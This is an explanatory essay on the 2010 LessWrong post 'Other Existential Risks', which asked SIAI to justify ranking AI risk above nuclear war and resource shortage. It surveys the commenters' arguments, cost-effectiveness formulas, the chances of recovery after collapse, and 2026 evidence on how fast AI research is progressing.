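# "Other Existential Risks" (2010) and the comparison of AI risk with nuclear war and other causes

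## The 2010 post and its central demand

*Other Existential Risks* is an essay about how to prioritize among dangers that could destroy humanity's future. A writer using the name multifoliaterose published it on 17 August 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. The essay criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman artificial intelligence and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argued that SIAI had never shown why this work should come ahead of work on nuclear war, resource shortage or any other possible catastrophe.

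In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. This includes extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but not a world war followed by recovery. The broader term global catastrophic risk covers worldwide disasters of both kinds. Bostrom ranked sudden ends roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, placing all-out nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, so SIAI had no settled ranking to rely on.

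SIAI said on its website that humanity would likely create a powerful AI in the coming decades. It wanted to keep unsafe AI from doing harm, encourage rational thought about humanity's future, and bring about Friendly AI, its name for a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Much of the public argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at SIAI. When newcomers to LessWrong raised objections, regulars sent them to his long series of essays on the site.

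One such newcomer, XiXiDu, provoked the August essay with a post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He asked how an outsider could tell SIAI's case from a consistent piece of fiction. He could follow much of the reasoning but could not judge how far to believe it, and he called the interlocking estimates "a castle in the air". He pointed out that no third party had reviewed the work, yet people were giving SIAI considerable amounts of money. He wondered why people who knew the subject, such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, seemed so unalarmed. Educated people outside the site had told him that too many questions were open to justify neglecting nearer risks that might also wipe us out. Despite these doubts, he mentioned in the comments that he donated to SIAI.

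Yudkowsky answered XiXiDu point by point. His rule for donations was to discount the good each option would do by the probability that the claims behind it are true, then give everything to the option with the highest expected return on the next dollar. Only a donor rich enough to lower that return has reason to split the money. For the probabilities, he referred XiXiDu to longer arguments elsewhere, chiefly his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself explosively fast. XiXiDu replied, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" Nobody can apply Yudkowsky's rule without them, and multifoliaterose's essay starts from their absence.

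### The claims and the demand

SIAI had not set out its position in a form that a critic could check, so multifoliaterose reconstructed it from the mission statement and from Yudkowsky's writings:

- Claim (1): for an organization with SIAI's resources, the best thing to do at the margin against existential catastrophe is to promote Friendly AI research, oppose unsafe AI and encourage rational thought.
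- Claim (2): charitable donors who want to reduce existential risk get the most for their money by giving to SIAI.
- Claim (1'): claim (1) without the part about rational thought.

The phrase "at the margin" makes (1) a claim about what the next dollar or hour achieves, given what everybody else is already doing. The next dollar may do more good when spent on a smaller danger. Claim (1) could also be true and (2) false, since SIAI might have picked the right problem and still have been the wrong group to fund. "Other Existential Risks" examines only (1'), leaving discussion of rational thought to a later post and setting the donation claim aside.

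multifoliaterose was "quite sure" that the reconstruction was roughly right and asked SIAI to confirm or correct it. An edit in September cited videos of Yudkowsky as some evidence that SIAI held (2), and allowed that Yudkowsky and SIAI were not the same thing. The essay therefore holds SIAI to a position that SIAI had not itself written down.

The post makes its demand in a single paragraph. Unsafe AI is not the only existential risk, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, kept a list of lectures on global catastrophic risks, several of which had nothing to do with future technology. Any argument for (1') must therefore include a numerical estimate of the expected impact of AI research, a similar estimate for other risks, and a comparison of the two. As far as multifoliaterose knew, SIAI had produced none of these. The author wanted any such work made public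 and considered (1') unsubstantiated until then.

"Other Existential Risks" mentions nuclear war only once, in brackets beside resource shortage, as an example of a danger that some people thought unlikely to kill everyone. One commenter complained that the title had promised nuclear war, pandemics and environmental collapse, but the text was mostly about how to evaluate SIAI. multifoliaterose acknowledged the point and invited suggestions for a new title. The essay uses the other risks as grounds for doubt, since anyone who ranks AI first has to explain why the others rank lower. Most of the rest of the essay responds to five reasons people gave for putting AI first, including that superhuman AI was near and that hardly anyone was working on its dangers.

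As worded, the demand is too strong. The same essay grants that (1') would be true if Yudkowsky were right that superhuman AI was coming within one to ten decades, and probably sooner rather than later in that range, and this concession doesn't depend on any figures about nuclear war. A commenter objected that nobody could supply the analysis at all, because anyone who knew precisely which obstacles stood in the way of a future technology would nearly have built it. On this view, one argues instead from the many separate routes to AI, which can strongly support a conclusion even while a lot of uncertainty remains. But that argument only addresses whether and when AI will arrive, and (1') also depends on what SIAI's work would do about it and what the same effort would do elsewhere.

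SIAI's published material did not help either. When one commenter offered a page on its website as its case, another replied that the page gave reasons to think that AI risk was worth working on and that SIAI was working on it, but no reason to think that SIAI was doing better than anyone else could against existential risk. The second commenter added, correctly, that other charities' pages were no different.

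The post's conclusion is milder than its demand. In multifoliaterose's opinion, nobody in 2010 had the information to say with any confidence which existential risks deserved top priority, so SIAI could credibly claim (1'), but not with confidence. Multifoliaterose preferred to learn more about all the risks before concentrating on one, but added "I might be totally wrong", and gave no numbers to support this preference either. Saying "we don't know yet" does require less proof than saying "this is best", but a charity has to spend its money on something, and spending it on gathering information also needs a justification.

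### The argument from authority

One way around the demand is to trust the people who make the claim. XiXiDu had asked why well-informed outsiders were not worried. Yudkowsky first sent him to a series of posts on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considered obviously correct, and suggested that he then try discussing it with his smart friends. Yudkowsky predicted that XiXiDu would find that they and his favorite science fiction writers were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong", and would stop supposing that they disagreed with SIAI because they knew something he did not.

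multifoliaterose took this to mean that people should believe SIAI because its staff were very smart, and objected first that intelligence is no guide to plans for human survival. The example is Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. René Thom, himself a winner of the Fields Medal, found his technical superiority "crushing". In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group, Survivre et Vivre, because the survival of the species seemed to him more urgent than mathematics. He handed out its documents at a congress in Nice from a small cardboard suitcase. A colleague remembered him as politically illiterate: when the French presidential election of 1965 went to a runoff, Grothendieck asked whether France would no longer have a president.

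The other objection was that SIAI would lose any comparison of credentials. Mikhail Gromov, a winner of the Abel Prize in mathematics, had told an interviewer that the Earth would run out of basic resources in about fifty years. Neither Gromov nor Yudkowsky had substantiated his fears, so multifoliaterose by default took Gromov more seriously. The post then called the comparison irrelevant, because evidence rather than credentials ought to settle such questions.

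The Grothendieck story is weak evidence. It is a single case, and it shows that he was bad at politics, which is not evidence that he misjudged the danger. One commenter thought he had behaved more rationally than any of his colleagues, and that his only mistake was not looking for a better use of his time than mathematics or protest.

Most of the objections to this part of the essay made a different point. Commenters said Yudkowsky had appealed to rationality, meaning skill at weighing evidence, which differs from intelligence. On that reading, a brilliant man with poor judgment about the world illustrates Yudkowsky's point. The most careful of these commenters agreed that the remark was an appeal to authority but argued that the authority was of a relevant kind. In this commenter's view, choosing among plans that other people have proposed mostly requires evaluating claims, and the many-worlds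 question tests that ability because people who get a simple question wrong have little chance with a hard one. Another commenter said XiXiDu had invited the appeal to authority by asking who believed what instead of addressing the arguments.

multifoliaterose had two answers. Grothendieck had been highly rational in his pursuit of mathematics and not at all in his efforts to save humanity, and the same could be true of Yudkowsky. How well does skill with the evidence on quantum mechanics carry over to the evidence on existential risk? That is an empirical question, and the two sides exchanged opinions about it without data. The second answer was that the commenters' defense would have been compelling if LessWrong or SIAI had published a detailed critical analysis of claims (1) and (2). Since neither had, readers could only take the conclusion on trust.

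The commenters were probably right about what Yudkowsky meant, but their reading does little to support (1'). Even a perfect judge of claims needs an estimate for nuclear war or resource shortage to compare with the one for AI, and SIAI had supplied neither.

### The advice to donors and the author's corrections

The essay was the second of four that multifoliaterose wrote about SIAI that August, and the posts before and after it brought money into the argument. The first, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), argued that giving to SIAI might make existential catastrophe more likely. It reasoned that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the person making it, and then of whatever else that person stands for. An advocate with low credibility can therefore leave an audience less willing to think about existential risk, even if everything the advocate says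 is true. The main example was a statement by Yudkowsky about who would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit him. Listeners could easily take this as a claim that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anybody else's.

The evidence for the effect was thin. multifoliaterose was a graduate student in pure mathematics who had met smart people in the field, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. No one knows whether they would otherwise have taken up existential risk. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI, thought SIAI had done the subject more good than harm, and multifoliaterose accepted that reasonable people could disagree about this. But multifoliaterose argued that even if gifts to SIAI helped on balance, donors would do better to withhold them and promise to pay once SIAI required its staff to guard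 against making claims that people find incredible.

Individual donors had some leverage over an organization of that size. A commenter who looked up SIAI's tax filing put its 2008 employee costs at about $200,000. A supporter commenting under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, who claimed to be "only upper middle class", reported having covered more than 3 percent of the year's operating costs.

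The third post, of 19 August, criticized Yudkowsky personally. The fourth, two days later, was about SIAI's transparency and accountability. In it, multifoliaterose advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends where it should go, and to wait for an existential risk charity that was open about its work. The original text also ranked SIAI below VillageReach and StopTB, two developing-world charities at the top of the charity evaluator GiveWell's list, even for donors who cared most about the far future. Shulman found this baffling. He argued that if SIAI did harm, a donor worried about existential risk could keep the money, so the aid charities added nothing to the argument, and that if SIAI did good, it should be compared with other efforts against existential risk. multifoliaterose removed the two charities from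 the post.

In the same discussion, a commenter writing on SIAI's behalf said that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, and admitted that SIAI did not know either, at least by any direct method. This admission bears directly on the August demand.

On 1 October 2010 multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, which lists eight mistakes, most of them in manner and presentation. The author had begun the series during the Singularity Summit, SIAI's conference, when its staff had no time to reply. The author had also criticized without praising, written while upset, and announced very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving reasons. On accountability, the author explained starting from a skeptical presumption about charities in general, which SIAI's supporters did not share and could not have guessed. The LessWrong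 writer Yvain had objected that a tuberculosis charity can count cases, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in cities destroyed per year while it was still going on. The author regretted not answering this objection in advance with a list of questions for existential risk charities that Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had drafted.

One of the eight mistakes, which went beyond tone, was that multifoliaterose had shown no drafts to anyone on SIAI's side. Long conversations with Shulman afterwards revealed what the author called "crucial misconceptions". SIAI had been doing things the author had not known about and now considered valuable, and some of its policies had looked worse from outside than they were. The list of mistakes does not include the demand for a quantitative comparison.

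On 24 February 2014 the author added a note at the top of *Other Existential Risks* saying that SIAI, by then called MIRI, had changed substantially and that the criticisms did not apply to it in its present form. In the matching note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, the author also conceded that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI to begin with, but still thought its concerns legitimate. The author did not mention in either note that SIAI or MIRI had published the comparison.

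## The reasons given for putting AI first, and the replies

SIAI had published no comparison of AI with other dangers, so people on LessWrong defended its priorities with less formal arguments. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose grouped these into five, lettered (A) to (E), and answered each in a paragraph. Most of the detailed reasoning was in the comments.

### Whether superhuman AI was close

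Argument (A) was that runaway superhuman AI would probably arrive soon. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence "in one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". multifoliaterose saw no reason to assign a high probability to such a short timescale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had challenged Yudkowsky about the timescale in a video dialogue, and multifoliaterose thought Yudkowsky had answered with throwaway remarks.

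Carl Shulman gave some reasons in a comment. The first was that the field had plenty of time left, since the ninety years from 2010 to 2100 were more than one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI research up to then.

He also considered computing hardware, which had improved much more predictably than theory. Cheap hardware makes some existing algorithms work better, as it had in computer vision and chess, and encourages people to invent algorithms that need a lot of it. Researchers can also run many more experiments. Software becomes more useful too, so the technology industry grows and hires more researchers, and products such as the internet and robots generate data for training and testing AI. Shulman conceded that theory might advance slowly however many people worked on it. Still, he thought these effects made AI more likely to arrive after computing costs had fallen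 a good deal further, and not too long after Moore's law, the steady fall in those costs, had ended.

His remaining reason was expected progress in brain imaging. Most neuroscientists were less optimistic about dates than the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but they widely agreed that imaging tools would improve by further orders of magnitude and reveal something about how the brain works. If that knowledge helps people build AI, they are more likely to succeed in the years soon after the improved tools arrive.

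multifoliaterose was glad "to finally be getting some engagement" on timing and promised to think about it. Shulman's point about the calendar is weak by itself, because a field can have ninety years and need two hundred. The hardware argument is much better. It describes a mechanism, and AI has since developed in roughly that way, through huge computations on huge collections of data. Brain imaging has contributed little.

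Another commenter argued that if every other approach to AI failed, engineers could still copy a human brain into a computer, and that the only obstacles were scanning technology and computing power. Simulated brains could run faster than biological ones and speed up AI research. This probably understates the difficulty, since a scan is useless until somebody knows which details of the brain to reproduce. But the argument makes it harder to claim that human-level AI is impossible.

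The sharpest disagreement came from a computer science graduate student of four years who did not work on AI but knew plenty of people who did. The student said that nobody in academia was working on general AI, and probably nobody in industry either, and that people who actually tried to give computers more human abilities considered it "an entirely science fictional goal". The student thought resource depletion, nuclear proliferation, asteroids and supervolcanoes were more useful targets. A commenter who studied how the brain computes had a different impression of academia and pointed to a conference on biologically inspired AI where researchers presented early general systems. This commenter put the threat from AI at 10 to 50 percent and thought no other existential danger came close, but admitted to being biased and gave no figures for the others.

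By late 2026 the student's picture was badly out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

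Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This matters for the forecast because a person or an AI has to choose which research to pursue.

AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies this effect inside one leading developer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the main estimate, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. He wrote that a naive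 extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in a continuing cycle, less than a year away. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The new evidence is weaker for argument (A), which was about *runaway* AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a loop in which more capable AI adds labor to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. He asked whether this loop would keep accelerating if the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. A shortage of computing power for experiments had not prevented the doubling of speed, which ruled out the most pessimistic views about such bottlenecks, but a shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore became much more inclined to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but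 only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion to follow.

Yudkowsky's forecast ranges from 2020 to 2110, which is wide enough to be fairly easy to satisfy. But multifoliaterose doubted even that, and the doubt is very hard to defend in 2026. This does not settle whether it was reasonable on the evidence available in 2010. Before Shulman's comment, hardly anyone on SIAI's side had given multifoliaterose reasons to examine.

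"Other Existential Risks" also made a mistake in the other direction when it conceded that claim (1') is true if Yudkowsky was right about the date. A danger can be close even if a small charity can do nothing about it. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter who took the danger from AI for granted made rough guesses about how much two approaches would reduce *P*, the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. The commenter guessed that SIAI's approach had a 0.1 percent chance of cutting *P* to a tenth of its size, which lowers it by 0.09 percent on average. Working within the existing AI research community had a 30 percent chance of cutting *P* to nine-tenths of its size, which lowers it by 3 percent on average, about 33 times as much. Somebody replied that SIAI could fund the second kind of work too.

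Even if AI is a near danger, working on AI might not be the best response. Someone arguing with Vladimir Nesov, a defender of SIAI's priorities on LessWrong, suggested that geopolitical stability could matter more, since a country at war might rush to build an unsafe AI out of desperation. If so, the prospect of superhuman AI arriving soon would strengthen the case for preventing war.

### Friendly AI as the answer to everything else

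Argument (B) is that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from all its other dangers. The commenter timtyler wanted humanity to get out of its "current vulnerable position as soon as possible" and thought this would mainly require intelligent machines. multifoliaterose agreed that a Friendly AI would be very welcome for this purpose and that this was, other things being equal, a special reason to favor work on AI. But human-level AI might be so far off that humanity would first have to survive the other dangers without its help.

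So the author's answer to (B) depended on the answer to (A), and both have weakened. timtyler's version has a different problem. It supports building intelligent machines quickly, whether or not they are friendly, and haste could make the danger from AI worse. Another commenter pointed out that timtyler was a technophile who did not speak for SIAI, and multifoliaterose replied that the post had treated his view as only one of many.

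Argument (C) is that humanity must eventually build a Friendly AI to survive in the long run, so it may as well work on that now. multifoliaterose attributed this to Nesov as one part of a sophisticated position. Nesov thought an explosion of machine intelligence was certain to come eventually, unless civilization ended first, though he did not think it was imminent. He thought its outcome would depend entirely on the values of whatever drove it, and that working out how to specify those values was a mathematical and philosophical problem that could easily take a hundred years. If the explosion came in a hundred years, starting ten years late could therefore be fatal. He also argued that humanity could not get Friendly AI by luck, whereas it might escape other dangers that way even if nobody worked on them.

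Nesov's opponent in that exchange expected real developers to take some care and produce something between a Friendly AI and a machine indifferent to people. Nesov answered that human values are too complicated to end up in a machine unless somebody deliberately puts them there, and that even a fairly small error could destroy most of the future's value. Another participant questioned whether the loss would be that large, arguing that if extra resources matter less and less once people have a lot, a small share of the reachable universe might satisfy most human aims. In that case, an AI that left humanity such a share would not cause a near-total loss.

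multifoliaterose's own objection to (C) was opportunity cost. Effort spent on Friendly AI is effort not spent on dangers that could strike sooner and that people could prevent. Nesov thought the benefits outweighed this cost, and the author thought the reverse.

The objection is valid but limited. Suppose humanity has a good future only if it survives until superhuman AI arrives, with probability *s*, and the AI then turns out well, with probability *f*. The chance of a good future is *s* × *f*. Both conditions are necessary, so we can't decide which to work on just because Friendly AI is necessary. With invented values of 0.9 for *s* and 0.2 for *f*, raising *f* by one percentage point adds 0.9 of a point to the chance of a good future, while raising *s* by one point adds only 0.2. This favors working on AI, but only because the invented value of *f* is lower than that of *s*, and only if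 raising either by a point takes the same resources. Neither Nesov nor multifoliaterose gave such figures.

Nesov's estimate of a hundred years is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's dates. If the problem takes a century to solve and superhuman AI comes in two or three decades, starting early is not enough. The research would have to go much faster than Nesov expected, or somebody would have to delay AI.

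The commenter rwallace thought that attempts to slow technology were the real danger. Somebody had argued that an organization like SIAI deserved some funding even if its work was not the best way to reduce existential risk. rwallace replied that the work was "not mitigation at all, it's exacerbation". In rwallace's view, humanity had to either advance or decline, because it still depended on nonrenewable resources and lived on a single planet, and any slowdown in technology gave disaster more time to strike while it was vulnerable. Replacing real research with pen-and-paper attempts to formalize Friendliness therefore meant choosing decline. rwallace was confident that some people would still be alive in 2100, but thought they might have no way left to save the species.

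Jonathan_Graehl answered that nobody should do such work if it were certain to be harmful, but that the harm was not certain and he saw some expected benefit. rwallace's argument also assumes that SIAI could have slowed AI research. That is hard to believe of such a small charity, and AI research has since sped up. The more general claim, that delay is dangerous, is true only if new technology removes more danger than it creates. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to be the largest danger will expect new technology to create more danger than it removes.

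### Whether nuclear war would be final

The last of the five arguments, (E), was that nuclear war and resource shortage seemed very unlikely to kill everyone and so were not really existential risks. multifoliaterose replied that any event that permanently prevented humans from creating a "transhuman paradise" counted as an existential risk, because of the astronomical waste. Bostrom's definition, which is not limited to extinction, supports this reply.

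"Astronomical waste", however, has two meanings that lead to very different conclusions about nuclear war. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom used the phrase for what humanity loses when its expansion into space is delayed. *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that later authors typically mean what humanity loses if expansion fails or goes wrong. Shulman, for example, applied the phrase to extinction by a sudden asteroid impact. multifoliaterose also meant permanent failure, but a commenter answered with Bostrom's figures for delay.

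Bostrom had calculated that, for a utilitarian who adds up all future welfare, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The future is so long and so large that starting late loses very little compared with never starting. The commenter imagined a disaster that would delay humanity's expansion by 10,000 years without ending its prospects. That delay is a thousandth of 10 million years, so avoiding it for certain is worth 0.001 of a percentage point of existential risk. Cutting the chance of the disaster by ten percentage points is worth a tenth of that, or one in a million. Since Bostrom wrote "over" 10 million years, the figure on his assumptions is lower still.

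multifoliaterose accepted the point and repeated that the worry was about permanent obstruction. The same arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the probability that humanity never recovers from such a disaster. A ten-point cut in the chance of the disaster then removes 10*q* points of existential risk. This equals the value of avoiding the delay when *q* is only one in 100,000. If *q* is 1 percent, the cut is worth 0.1 of a point, a thousand times as much as avoiding the delay. A utilitarian of this sort should therefore care about almost nothing except whether recovery is possible. People who give more weight to the deaths in the war itself have a strong reason to prevent it whatever the answer.

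Paul Crowley knew of arguments that a nuclear war could prevent recovery forever, but was not sure the risk was high. He also called runaway global warming that turned Earth into another Venus an existential risk, but not a likely one. JoshuaZ thought such warming extremely unlikely for thousands of years, and expected that people could retreat towards the poles even if warming were severe.

JoshuaZ was more worried about fuel. Industrial civilization had developed using easily accessible oil, coal and ores, and had used up much of them. Survivors left with Bronze Age or even late Roman technology might not have enough accessible energy to rebuild an industrial civilization. JoshuaZ suspected that enough remained in 2010, but thought this would become less likely every year. Inventing fusion power would not help, because people who had lost the technology could not use it. JoshuaZ saw this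 as a reason to conserve fossil fuels for a civilization that has to start again.

Shulman thought the important question was how much slack there had been in humanity's first rise. A new civilization could grow plants for fuel and get a fair amount of electricity from rivers. He thought it would recover, "probably but not very confidently". JoshuaZ added that the survivors would have a small advantage, since metals that are hard to extract from ore, such as copper and aluminum, would be lying around already refined.

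A third commenter, ewbrownv, doubted that a collapse could go so deep, arguing that no society with colonial-era technology had ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level. To cause such a fall, a disaster would have to kill more than 99 percent of the population and keep the survivors from forming towns for a couple of generations, and the survivors would still have books. ewbrownv thought people found the scenario plausible because they had seen it so often in fiction. JoshuaZ objected that societies at other levels of technology had slid backwards, and saw no reason why a modern one could not. ewbrownv replied that simple societies collapse when they lose a resource they cannot replace, and that societies with more technology have more substitutes. A society that cannot run its nuclear plants can fall back on oil, gas, coal, hydropower or windmills, and rebuild from whatever level it can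 sustain.

This is a good reason to expect recovery from most disasters, but it does not fully answer JoshuaZ. Some of the lower steps on ewbrownv's ladder are fuels whose most accessible deposits earlier generations already used. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because societies that suffered disasters in the past few centuries usually had intact neighbors to trade with and learn from, and after a global war there might be none. Nobody in the thread estimated how much accessible coal would remain or how many people would survive to dig it. Shulman's "probably" also allows for *q* to be thousands of times larger than one in 100,000.

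Effective altruists later modelled the question in dispute. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides recovery into stages, including a preindustrial one, an industrial one and a "time of perils", in which civilization can again produce technology capable of throwing it back to an earlier stage or doing something as bad as extinction. Shulman and ewbrownv were discussing whether survivors could get through the early stages. Those who did would then face the dangers of advanced technology a second time.

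A war could increase or reduce those later dangers. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed that nuclear war lowered the chance of a good outcome from superhuman AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. A second participant broke this figure into three probabilities: that a war would happen, that the outcome would otherwise be good, and that a war would prevent that good outcome. With one in five for the first and one in four for the second, the original guess implied a 2 to 20 percent chance for the third. The second participant thought this range plausible but noted that war might also help. A third suspected that it would, because people would have more time to think about existential risk while they rebuilt. Others expected survivors to think less clearly and take fewer precautions with dangerous technology.

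The first participant responded to this uncertainty by arguing that if harm is twice as likely as a benefit of the same size, the expected harm is one-third of the original figure (two-thirds minus one-third). On these guesses, eliminating a one-in-five chance of nuclear war would be worth as much as cutting existential risk by at least 0.03 percentage points. Avoiding the same chance of a 10,000-year delay would be worth a cut of 0.0002 percentage points.

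## Calculating what another dollar buys

The remaining argument for putting AI first, argument (D), was about neglect. Vladimir Nesov and Paul Crowley had suggested that risks from advanced technology got much less attention than other existential risks, so an extra hour or dollar would do more there. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose answered that every existential risk got very little attention, and asked Crowley whether the most neglected problem was the one where he could do the most good, since people may neglect a problem because they know they can't do anything about it.

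Carl Shulman replied that most existential risks get attention because of smaller, more likely forms of the same danger. Funders support research against engineered diseases mainly because an outbreak could kill many people, rather than because a pathogen could kill everyone. People work against nuclear war much more because of the casualties they expect than because a nuclear winter might be surprisingly severe. In 2010, AI risk got little attention of this kind. Shulman saw a beginning in "machine ethics", a field in which military drones had increased interest. But he noted that people had done little about the danger in the early days of AI research, when researchers were fairly confident of succeeding soon.

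This is a good answer because it attributes the neglect of AI to the lack of small AI disasters to prepare for, without supposing that the problem was hopeless. It also means that a lot of the money spent on preventing nuclear war reduces existential risk as a side effect, since making any nuclear war less likely also reduces the chance of one that humanity couldn't recover from. But it isn't a reason to think that work on AI would achieve anything.

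### A formula for the next dollar

One commenter thought "some sort of formula" could compare the risks, and listed three inputs for each: the probability *p* that it causes an existential disaster, the amount *S* that people currently spend on it, and the relative fall *r* in the risk that 1 percent more spending would bring. The commenter didn't write the formula out, but it follows from the inputs. An extra 1 percent costs 0.01 × *S* dollars and lowers the risk by *p* × *r*, so each dollar lowers it by

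*p* × *r* / (0.01 × *S*)

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Risk | *p* | *S* | *r* | Fall in risk per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $100 million | 0.1% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| B | 10% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| B, if harder to reduce | 10% | $1 billion | 0.01% | 10⁻¹² |
| A, if easier to reduce | 1% | $100 million | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ |

B is ten times as likely as A but already gets ten times the money, so a donor should be indifferent between them. At 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, a million dollars reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The two are no longer equal when *r* differs, and in the last two rows a dollar spent on A reduces risk a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on B, even though A is the smaller danger.

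In these terms, argument (D) is that *S* was tiny for AI, and multifoliaterose's answer is that *r* might be tiny too. Suppose the whole world spent $200,000 a year on AI risk, about what SIAI paid its staff in 2008. With *p* and *r* as in the first row, a dollar would then buy 500 times as much as it does for A. To cancel this advantage, *r* would have to be 500 times smaller, or 0.0002 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Nobody could tell those two values apart when the extra 1 percent of spending is $2,000. The formula gives neglect a lot of weight, but for an extremely neglected cause its result depends on a value of *r* that can't be observed.

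The commenter added two inputs for people who give time: the dollar value of an hour's work by a well-suited person, and how an hour of their own work compares. Someone with the right skills might therefore work on AI while donating to a group concerned with nanotechnology.

Effective altruists later used the same calculation under another name. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, then wrote it as a product of three factors. For existential risk, importance is *p*, the risk that solving the whole problem would remove. Tractability is *r*, the share of the problem that 1 percent more resources would solve. Neglectedness is 1 / (0.01 × *S*), the percentage by which one more dollar increases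 the resources. Multiplying the three gives the LessWrong formula.

### Whether the inputs mean anything

A commenter called taw thought that people could only make up *p* and *r*, and did not see how to calculate even *S* sensibly for most risks. taw argued that long-term prediction had such a dismal record that no way of inventing numbers was better than any other. Some people on LessWrong held that a rational person can attach a probability to anything. taw replied that people start from wildly different probabilities, and that there was far too little evidence about Friendly AI or runaway nanotechnology to make their estimates converge.

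Another commenter repeatedly asked taw how anyone should then decide, since we will either act on a risk or not. taw expected society to decide as it always does, through bad reasoning, self-serving lies and inertia. The only improvement, taw thought, would be to drop the "rationality theater" and admit that we don't have a clue. When asked again, taw said that none of the proposed alternatives had a better record than tossing a coin.

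taw was right about the inputs, but this doesn't favor any other method. If the numbers are worthless, so are the reasons for leaving spending where it is. taw also made comparisons, calling it "extremely unlikely" that the Earth would stop in its orbit while refusing to put a number on it. A third commenter suggested building on judgments like that: list the risks, ask why one seems likelier than another, and try to finish with a better-reasoned view than at the start. This works when one danger is likelier, less funded and easier to reduce than the other. When the three rankings conflict, as they may for AI and nuclear war, people need at least rough sizes.

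taw allowed one exception, asteroids, and Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, showed how the sum goes there. An asteroid like the one that struck at the time of the dinosaurs' extinction arrives about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact. Kaas treated this as removing the century's risk, which is a fall of 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar. The geological record supplies *p*, and astronomers can count how much of the sky they have searched.

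AI has no such record. SIAI's representative had admitted that the organization knew of no direct way to measure its work's effect on existential risk.

### Two early estimates

Anna Salamon of SIAI had already given a rough figure for AI before multifoliaterose asked for one. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, she estimated that research on AI risk saved about eight lives per dollar in expectation, counting only people already alive. A commenter under *Other Existential Risks* mentioned her talks as useful material for a page explaining why people should donate.

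Dividing eight lives by a world population of about seven billion gives a fall in extinction risk of just over 10⁻⁹ per dollar, or about 0.1 percentage points per million dollars. At that rate, less than a billion dollars would eliminate even a 100 percent risk. So the estimate can only hold for the first dollars, and even then it implies that a very small field could make remarkable progress. Kaas thought one could quibble with several of the steps and lower the estimate by a few orders of magnitude. He also thought the comparison with foreign aid was not quite fair, because Salamon had estimated the value of research into which policies would help, while the aid charities did things like hand out mosquito nets. Her figure provides only half of the comparison multifoliaterose wanted, because it doesn't cover what the same money would do against nuclear war.

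In *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*, Recumbent (2011) tried to compare all the causes in one spreadsheet. He posted it on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, after spending much of his free time for seven years looking for the most important cause. He had started with climate change, then moved to global poverty, where he found that money was about a hundred times as cost-effective at helping people. For disasters with little direct evidence, he assumed that the value of more work is proportional to the expected damage divided by the effort already being made.

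Recumbent estimated that at least 10³⁰ expected future minds were at stake, allowing a 1 percent chance that minds would one day run on computers and a 10 percent chance that civilization would capture most of the sun's energy. Assuming a 1 percent probability of a bad outcome from superhuman AI, he ranked work on AI above everything except physics disasters and a giant asteroid "by about 20 orders of magnitude". For one of the physics disasters, an experiment that destroys the surrounding universe, he started from a published risk of one in 50 million. He thought his conclusions about priorities would hold despite any error smaller than ten orders of magnitude.

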